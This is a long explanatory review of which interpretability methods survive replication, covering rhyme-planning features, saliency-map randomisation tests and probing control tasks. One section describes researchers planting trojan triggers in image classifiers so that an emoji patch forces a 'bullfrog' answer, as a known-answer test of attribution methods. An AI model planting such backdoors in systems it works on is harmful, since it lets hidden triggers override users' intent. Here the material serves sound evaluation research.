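# Forecasting Which Interpretability Methods Will Survive Replication

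## What it means for an interpretability result to hold up

Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Developers design a training process, and the network learns from data which steps to follow. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Understanding them could let people watch a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, change how it behaves, or predict what it will do in untested situations.

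Several of the many interpretability methods researchers have built drew a lot of attention for early results that later shrank or turned out to have a less interesting explanation. Whether anyone could have predicted this in time depends partly on what it takes for a result to hold up, and people use "replicated" to mean at least three different things.

### Weights, activations and methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small network as an example. It has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1. A network's weights are numbers learned in training that then stay fixed. In this network, every connection could have a weight of 1, with an output unit that gives 1 whenever its inputs add up to at least 1. Activations are the numbers a network computes for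 a particular input. Here, A and B are both 1 when X is 1 and both 0 when X is 0. A large language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

An interpretability method takes a trained network, usually with some inputs, and returns a claim about what the network represents or computes. On the toy network, a method might hold one unit at 0 and record the output. When B is held at 0, Y still equals X every time, so the method returns the claim "the network gets its answer through A". The measurement is correct, but the claim is less secure, because holding A at 0 first would have led to the same claim about B.

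### Three tests that share a name

Machine learning has no settled vocabulary for replication. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, cite a survey in which 45% of papers used "reproducibility", "repeatability" and "replicability" interchangeably.

The simplest test of a result is whether repeating the work produces the same numbers. Often it doesn't. Snelleman and colleagues quote a success rate of 50.0% for a set of 30 highly cited AI studies, and an estimate of 63.5% for machine learning. In the interpretability paper *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code again on a different graphics card changed several scores by up to 0.21 in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that re-ran experiments by AI research agents. One agent had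 reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly does a given job. The checker got 0.72, which is a better score, but the difference is still a concern if nobody can explain it.

A result can also repeat exactly and still apply to only one network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what should carry over to other networks. The case study follows attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and focuses on those that look at the immediately preceding token. Trott tracked them through training in four sizes of model, with nine random seeds for each size. These heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly all the models, and a single curve for all the models fitted very closely (R² of 0.95). The heads' location in the network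 varied considerably more. So a claim about when these heads form seems to generalize across models, while a claim about which layer they are in may not. The models were also closely related and had the same training data, which makes this about the easiest test of generalization.

Trott's best candidate for a finding that generalizes more widely is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths.

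Whether a result holds up also depends on whether a simpler method, the baseline, would have done as well. The baseline can be as simple as picking components at random. The checker in *The Story is Not the Science* flagged a circuit that was supposed to explain how a model deals with unanswerable questions, because knocking out the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of knocking out random components. Schemes for classifying reproducibility tend to leave this test out. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* uses a scheme that separates repeating the procedure, getting the same results and reaching the same conclusions. A method could pass all three tests even if a random pick beat it. That would nearly rule it out for someone choosing a method, since there is little reason to learn a complicated tool when a simpler one does better.

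### The number and the claim built on it

People want an interpretability result to give both a number that replicates and a correct explanation of that number. The number can replicate even if the explanation is wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it starts the line that ends on it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line on "rabbit". The researchers looked at the model's features, which are patterns in its activations that a second network has learned to identify. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed those features and injected the feature for another word. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word's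 feature made the line end on that word 70% of the time.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the same kind of intervention on four small open models, in seven combinations of model and feature set. All seven reproduced the shape of the original graph, with a spike at one position and nothing elsewhere. But the spike had moved to the end of the prompt, right before the next word to be generated, and interventions at the line break did not change the rhyme. The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations.

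Jacopin then had the models compose the whole line. In one model, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but had no effect on the rhyme six words later. The last experiment, without using features, replaced all of one model's activations at the line break with those from a near-identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance.

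The graph replicated in small open models, but the planning did not. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right. Claude 3.5 Haiku is, by Jacopin's estimate, a hundred to a thousand times larger than these models, and the search for features worked differently. Jacopin also notes that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found rhyme planning in open models, and more of it in larger ones. Still, a 2025 prediction that the graph would reappear in small open models would have been correct, while a prediction that these same models would show planning has not yet come true.

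Class-selective neurons, which respond to one particular output class such as "dog", are a similar case. The neurons really were selective, but according to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), their selectivity turned out to be a side effect of training and gave no workable way to interpret networks that perform well, despite its early promise.

### A dead salmon and four kinds of failure

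A neuroscience study shows how running many tests can produce a false result. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A typical scan divides into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for activity. At a threshold of p < 0.001, noise alone would make about 130 appear active. The scan showed an apparently active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at relaxed thresholds.

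Every major software package for such analyses already included the correction, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* reported results without it. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system has no relevant mechanism in it. There are many such cases. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter, can look sensible even after the network's weights have been randomised. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, can detect sentiment above chance in a language model (BERT) with random weights. Méloux and colleagues sort the ways an analysis can go wrong into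 four kinds in a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised.

Estimation error is ordinary noise that the researcher fails to allow for, as when another random seed or sample of prompts produces a different circuit. The salmon is also an example. Misspecification means that even the best explanation a method allows fits badly. This happens when the method is limited to a single direction in activation space but the network represents the concept across several. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the toy network with its two copies. The remaining kind of error is a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. For example, a researcher may find that a probe can read a concept from the activations and report that the network computes with that concept.

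Standard statistics can deal with noise, and a comparison with a randomised network catches much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deeper trouble, and the toy network makes it easy to see why. They call a task identifiable when exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest expected error. Suppose an explanation is a set of units, and its error L is how often the output comes out wrong with every other unit held at 0. If X equals 1 with probability p, then

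L({A}) = L({B}) = L({A, B}) = 0, and L(∅) = p.

The explanations A, B and {A, B} all fit the data perfectly, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either, because that rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves A and B tied.

Testing the explanations by intervening on individual units does help. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, so only {A, B} survives. With two units, it is obvious which interventions to try. Large networks have backup pathways that may matter in some contexts and lie idle in others, and Méloux and colleagues concede that finding the right interventions there is an open problem.

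Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these problems so far, including random baselines, are statistical ones that people introduced one case at a time. That is a reason to apply them everywhere from the start, rather than treat the problems as early flaws in particular methods that better methods will fix.

### From observation to counterfactual

When a claim doesn't match the measurement behind it, the claim is usually stronger than the measurement supports. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes this gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its running example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines to help with a harmful request.

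Observation provides the weakest evidence. Suppose a researcher records the activations at some layer and finds that they predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal. For example, an earlier layer might encode that the request mentions explosives, and that might cause both the recorded activations and the refusal.

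The researcher has to intervene to rule this out, by overwriting the activations and checking whether the model refuses more or less often. If it does, changing these activations changes refusals on average over the tested prompts. Another pathway might affect refusals equally well, so the researcher has found one way to influence refusal but cannot yet call it the mechanism. The experiment also doesn't show what will happen with a new jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around the refusals.

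The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. An example is whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. An average over many prompts cannot settle that, since it does not show which prompts flipped. A researcher can run the same prompt again with the activation changed, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also needs a statement of what else stays fixed. They leave open when such a re-run counts as a counterfactual.

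In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The labels rely on verbs such as "encodes", which some writers may use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to immature terminology than to unreliable findings. That caveat is fair, but readers who take the verbs literally will still overrate many results.

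### Investing without a scoreboard

This matters most to people who are about to invest in a method, meaning to spend time or money on it before most of the checks on it are done. A researcher may be committing a year of work, a team its agenda, and a funder a whole programme. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which sets out the problems the field might do best to prioritise, is a synthesis that Apollo Research wrote on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences.

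In other areas of AI, a benchmark can expose a weak method quickly by measuring how often a model is right on items with known answers. Méloux and colleagues credit benchmarks of this kind with most of the progress in AI. Interpretability has no equivalent that everyone accepts. To score a method for finding honesty inside a network, one would need to know where in the network honesty is, if it is anywhere, and nobody knows that. Substitute measures can mislead. One of them checks whether a verbal description of a feature predicts when the feature is active, but Joshi and colleagues point out that even random structure can score highly on it.

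So a weak method tends to last until somebody runs a comparison that could expose its weakness. Researchers now have slightly more incentive to do this. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability in 2026. It also runs an accompanying challenge in which entrants test published results against random and trivial baselines and on new data. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, will experiment with an official track for such studies in the same year, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

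Jacopin sent an early version of the rhyme study to the BlackboxNLP track. A reviewer asked how small an effect the experiment could have detected, and the larger rerun that followed showed that the injected word was merely opening the line. By then the original claim had circulated for over a year.

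## Saliency maps and the randomised-network test

A saliency map is a picture, the same size as the image a network has classified, that marks which pixels supposedly mattered for the answer. If a network labels a photograph "junco", the map might be bright on the bird and dark on the branches behind it. Such maps could help an engineer find mistakes, as when a map highlights the hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, which suggests that the classifier learned to rely on the stamp. By 2018 many methods existed for making these maps, and researchers often judged them by how convincing the pictures looked. Then one comparison, which was easy to run, damaged the reputation of several methods. Critics have since attacked the comparison, partly with good reason.

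### How the maps are computed

The simplest method takes a derivative. Write x for the image, as a long list of pixel values, and S(x) for the score the network gives to one class, such as "junco". The gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which is one number per pixel: how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a toy model with two pixels and S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2) for every image. In a deep network the map differs from image to image, and the computer gets it by backpropagation, the same backward pass through the layers that training uses.

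Gradient maps tend to look speckled, so people have tried to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, then multiplies that average by the image in much the same way.

Guided Backprop changes the backward pass. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. In ordinary backpropagation, a unit that gave 0 on the way forward blocks the signal on the way back. Guided Backprop also blocks any signal that is negative when it arrives. If f is the unit's activation and R is the signal coming down from the layer above, the unit passes on

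R if f > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0.

The pictures have crisp outlines, but they no longer show the derivative of the score, and it isn't obvious what they show instead.

GradCAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids A¹, A², and so on, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. GradCAM gives grid k a weight αₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to 0:

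E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

GradCAM produces a blurry heatmap, ideally over the right object. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail.

### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a saliency map stays the same when those weights are randomised, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

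In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in stages. They computed the map for an image, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until nothing learned remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

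In the other test, researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 3, and train a new network of the same design. The network can only memorise these labels; the networks in the study learned more than 95% of them but did no better than guessing on new images. Researchers then compare this network's maps with those from a network trained on the real labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map looks the same for both networks, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

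Besides Inception v3, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one plain multi-layer, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). It compared maps by rank correlation, once with the signs of the map values and once with absolute values only. For ImageNet it added SSIM, which compares the local structure of two pictures, and another image-processing measure that compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, it compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all the measures came out at almost exactly 0.

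Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed a lot when layers of the network were randomised, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. The original paper reported that their maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random. In one example, from a contest to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backprop produced maps that looked practically identical for a trained network and an entirely random one.

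Adebayo and colleagues later withdrew the strongest version of this claim in an erratum on their code page. Guided Backprop maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but they become distorted once the randomisation reaches the lower layers. The map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input image, and Adebayo and colleagues consider their overall findings unchanged.

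Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the maps no longer preserved which pixels counted for "junco" and which counted against it.

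### A picture that needs no network

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no training and no network, so its output can't contain information about a network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that several of the maps were strikingly similar to it. The maps from Guided Backprop and its variants were the closest matches.

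The edge detector's pictures also look like good explanations. Most ImageNet photographs show one object in focus, so the strongest edges are often on the object the network is classifying. A viewer who expects an explanation to highlight a bird will see the bird's outline and find the picture plausible. Plausible pictures are therefore weak evidence that a method is good. If a useless method produces them nearly as often as a good one, seeing one should hardly change the odds.

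Adebayo and colleagues also used a network with a single convolutional layer to work out why edges appear in such maps. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In an even stretch of sky, the pattern of on and off positions is the same around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, which changes the gradient even if the filter is untrained.

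Methods that multiply the gradient by the input show the digit in an MNIST image even if the gradient is random, because the background pixels are exactly 0 and so the product is 0 there.

The comparison shows that a method can't be chosen reliably by eye, but it doesn't prove that a method is wrong. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is roughly an edge detector, so a correct explanation of it might well show edges. The same problem would arise with a deep network that relies on outlines.

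### The warnings before 2018

Guided Backprop dates from 2014, and researchers had published reasons for doubt before the randomisation tests. *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), which Adebayo and colleagues cite, examined deconvolutional networks, the family of methods on which Guided Backprop builds. It showed that some of these methods produce maps that hardly depend on which neuron they are supposed to explain. This is close to the 2018 result, since such maps are unlikely to reveal much about the network's decision.

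Nie, Zhang and Patel offered a theoretical explanation in 2018. They showed, according to Adebayo and colleagues, that under certain conditions Guided Backprop and the related deconvolution method partly reconstruct the input image, even when the network's weights are random. This would explain why the maps have crisp outlines and why they don't change when the weights are randomised.

But users didn't need the theory, or any special insight into Guided Backprop, to run the test. Every training run begins with a network of random weights, and computing a second map takes seconds, so a sceptical user could have tried it in 2014. For someone deciding whether to invest in a method, it matters more that this quick check was available for four years than who published first.

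*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* received mostly favourable reviews at NeurIPS (then NIPS) in 2018. One reviewer rated it marginally below acceptance for lack of numbers and discussion. Another raised their rating to 8 after the rebuttal. The third gave it a 7 and wrote that the test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones", which is still a fair summary of the test's limits.

This third reviewer also had doubts about the experiment itself. The reviewer thought the paper's description of Guided Backprop looked wrong and asked whether the code was right. The Guided GradCAM pictures seemed identical to the Guided Backprop ones, even in a corner where GradCAM was 0 and its product with Guided Backprop should have been 0 too. The reviewer also asked what would happen if the randomisation began at the input and worked upwards. The published paper has an appendix figure on this,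 but its main results run from the top down. It was a good question, because the later erratum reported distortion precisely when the lower layers became random. The erratum does not explain what caused the original error, so it is unclear whether the reviewer had spotted it.

### Verdicts that depend on the set-up

The broader criticism is that the test's result can depend on the task, the similarity measure and the order in which layers are randomised.

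Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concentrated on the task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A random network with a sensible architecture may already respond to the digit, and a trained network certainly should. A good method would then highlight the digit in both cases and fail the test for being right. They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to test it. Their remedy is to average the difference between maps over several tasks:

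Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case where the sum includes only natural tasks.

They then built tasks that a trained network can only solve by using a particular part of the image. One used pairs of small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups of classes. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. This held for both plain gradients and Guided Backprop, so Guided Backprop passed. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a score, which is a little awkward given the history. But looking at the pictures is a more legitimate test here than it was with the junco,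 because the right answer was known in advance.

Results on images do not carry over to text either. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran Integrated Gradients on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. On images, the maps kept the structure of the input as the weights became random. Without the final multiplication by the input, the maps soon looked random, and the SSIM score fell by almost half. On text, the method was sensitive to the weights with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the importance of all of them, so the effects of the multiplication mostly cancel out. The finding that Integrated Gradients fails the test therefore applies to images and to the version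 that multiplies by the input.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If one of the maps is noise, the covariance is 0 on average and the factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to 0 when the variances are large. In this test low similarity counts as success, so a method that returned noise would do superbly. The 2018 calibration had already shown noise scoring almost exactly 0. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which means that part of their good result may come from being speckled.

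Their other objection is to the order of randomising layers, starting from the top. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot either, whatever its weights. A faithful map must give that pixel no relevance both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be partly similar. In VGG-16 with its upper layers randomised, a lake surface and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, retain even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its class scores still correlated with the old ones.

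They came to this because two tests conflicted. In an occlusion test, researchers blur the regions that a map marks as important and measure how far the network's score for the class drops. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better on this test than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Several of the authors helped to invent LRP, which scores poorly on the randomisation test, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their argument about noise is algebraic and does not depend on who makes it.

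In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Two of the four authors had also worked on the Binder paper, so their criticism is not entirely independent. One of their versions averages maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This hurt gradient-based methods most, as expected if noise had been helping them. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16.

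Their other version drops the comparison of two pictures. It measures how disordered the values in a map are, using the entropy ξ of their histogram, and calculates

(ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network).

A random network's output is more disordered than a trained one's, so a faithful saliency map should also become more disordered when the weights are randomised. The version of the test based on this idea ranked Guided Backprop above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on the weights, but none did well in absolute terms.

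The new ranking isn't definitive. In some settings the new version of the test still ranked a map of random values above GradCAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the old test and both new ones, and every average fell between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

### What a pass and a fail license

Failing the test shows that a saliency map does not depend on what the network learned if the whole network was randomised and the task should lead the trained network to respond to different parts of the image than the random one. Such a map is unsuitable for debugging that network. If only the top layers were randomised, a similar map may be correct. On images with one centred object, the two networks may be responding to the same thing.

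A pass is much less informative than a failure, because it shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass but explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as sanity checks rather than a verdict on existing methods, and none of the critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Researchers have since applied the same comparison to probes and sparse autoencoders.

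The 2018 test was a good reason not to rely on Guided Backprop without further evidence, but a poor reason to trust GradCAM. To find out whether a method that passes is any good, researchers need to try it on a case where the right answer is known.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can test a saliency map against a known answer by deliberately planting a bug in the network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, which are bugs that make a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. They pasted a small patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. After training, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time, and the other three patches worked 92% to 98% of the time. The emoji is almost certainly what causes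 the "bullfrog" answer in these pictures, so a good saliency map should highlight it.

Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods (methods that assign importance to parts of an input) on two networks with these trojans. They measured the correlation between each map and the true outline of the patch for 100 images, and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the baseline. Plain gradient saliency and four other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

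The test favoured the methods by giving them images that already contained the trigger, which someone hunting for an unknown bug would not have. The score may be a little harsh, though, because a map that highlighted only the emoji's eyes would correlate poorly with the full patch and still alert a human. Occlusion is well suited to a solid patch in one place, but it has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. Still, most of these off-the-shelf methods from a popular software library could not reliably beat a tool that makes no use of the network.

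Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, did something similar with about 45,000 brain scans, but changed what the network had to predict rather than the images. They first took a network that estimated age from brain scans and compared its maps for patients with multiple sclerosis with those for healthy controls. LRP indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, in patients, while SmoothGrad indicated that it relied on them less. Both methods used the same network and scans, so at least one had to be wrong.

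To test which methods to trust, Siegel and colleagues needed targets that depend on a single known region. The raw volume of a brain structure is unsuitable because it correlates with head size, age and the size of other structures. A network could estimate the hippocampus from the ventricles, and a map highlighting the ventricles would then be correct. They therefore took each measurement, removed the part that other brain measurements could predict, and trained networks on what was left. When they blanked out the target region in the scans, the networks could predict almost nothing (R² near 0). Anything a map highlighted outside the region was therefore an error by the method, not a shortcut the network had learned.

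GradCAM often failed to pick out the right region, even for simple targets. LRP marked large areas irrelevant to the task, often along high-contrast borders. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was consistently accurate, even on scattered lesions whose position differs from patient to patient. However, its maps needed some smoothing and were less sharp for individual patients with complicated patterns.

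The order reversed on ImageNet with a two-dimensional version of the same network. LRP and GradCAM scored well, and SmoothGrad did worse. This result is less secure because the methods were scored against the outline of the object in each photograph, and a network may use the background. But the brain-scan result doesn't depend on it. GradCAM had passed the randomisation tests in 2018 and still couldn't find the part of the brain that carried the signal.

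Siegel and colleagues suspect that researchers tuned GradCAM and LRP to photographs, which have sharp-edged objects, while brain scans have faint and spread-out features. They think LRP may be fixable, since its most basic form, gradient-times-input, did well on the scans. The rules that people added to make LRP work on photographs may be the problem. The study covered only two types of scan and no transformers, the architecture behind language models, so SmoothGrad's success may not extend to other data or models.

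As of 2025, brain-imaging researchers still used GradCAM and LRP more than any other attribution methods, and Siegel and colleagues suggest that earlier findings based on them may need to be re-examined. No method has performed best across photographs, text and scans. As of 2026, users have to test their chosen method on data like their own, with planted answers. A good ImageNet score can't replace that test, and choosing by ImageNet score would have led to the wrong methods for brain scans.

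## Probing classifiers and control tasks

Most research on saliency maps deals with images, while language researchers have relied more on probes. They use probes to test whether they can tell from a network's activations that, for example, a word is a noun or a sentence is in the past tense. Early probes had high accuracy, but probes on untrained networks scored nearly as well, and researchers then spent years working out what the scores meant. Researchers still use probes in 2026, but the best-supported use is more modest than many people first expected.

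### How a probe works

A researcher takes a trained network, keeps its weights fixed and runs labelled text through it. For each word, the researcher records the activations at one layer as a vector h. A linear probe then computes

softmax(Ah + b),

which gives one probability per label. Training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, and the probe's score is its accuracy on new sentences. With just two labels, the probe amounts to a single direction in activation space plus a threshold.

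In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network. They trained a linear probe on each layer and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The probes predicted the same classes as the network, so the result needs little interpretation.

A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret when the network wasn't trained to predict the label. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote that if a probe can tell a sentence's tense, the network is "storing readable tense information". Other researchers used probes to test much stronger claims about how a network does its task.

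A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the property being probed, for two reasons. The probe has its own training data, so it may learn the task itself and need the activations only to tell one word from another. The network may also carry information that its later layers ignore. Suppose one number in the activations records whether the word has a capital letter, and every later layer gives that number a weight of 0. A probe could read capitalisation perfectly, but changing the number would never change the output.

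### Random labels for real words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The paper uses ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The main task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be an adverb everywhere and "ran" a determiner. ELMo can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up afterwards. The only way for a probe to get them right is to recognise the word and memorise its tag. For words missing from the probe's training data it can only guess. Selectivity is then

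accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Out of 1,000 words, a linear probe tags 972 correctly on average and a larger probe, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, tags 973, so their accuracy is almost equal. On the random tags, the linear probe gets 712 right and the larger one 928. Selectivity is therefore 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe can learn almost any table of words and tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech. The probe may still have found real grammatical structure, but its accuracy can't show whether it did.

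Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, each distinct word was assigned one rule for its parent, which was always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence or always the last.

| Probe | Task | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
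| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Grammatical parent | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Grammatical parent | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

When predicting each word's grammatical parent, the larger probe did slightly better with the made-up rules than with English grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech and made it far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, mostly didn't improve selectivity. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so using one is only a partial remedy.

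The two probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear one usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two cues, the plural ending and the proper name, into a category that the activations did not encode.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. A low selectivity score is therefore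 a reason to examine a probe further, but it doesn't settle whether the probe is bad.

### Untrained encoders

Conneau and colleagues had already published a simpler check. They probed sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector, for ten properties, and included encoders with random weights. A probe on one encoder, trained to translate English into French, identified the tense of the main verb 89.5% of the time. With random weights, the same encoder gave 89.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe was far better at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained when the encoder was random (88.8% against 58.3%). Training did help with some properties, such as the sentence's top-level grammatical structure, where the score rose from 71.8% to 81.9%.

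The random encoder benefited from its inputs, which were word vectors already trained on a large body of text. Averaging those vectors, with no encoder, gave 89.1% on tense. The test verbs never appeared in the probe's training data, but verbs in the same English sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could use the other verbs to predict it.

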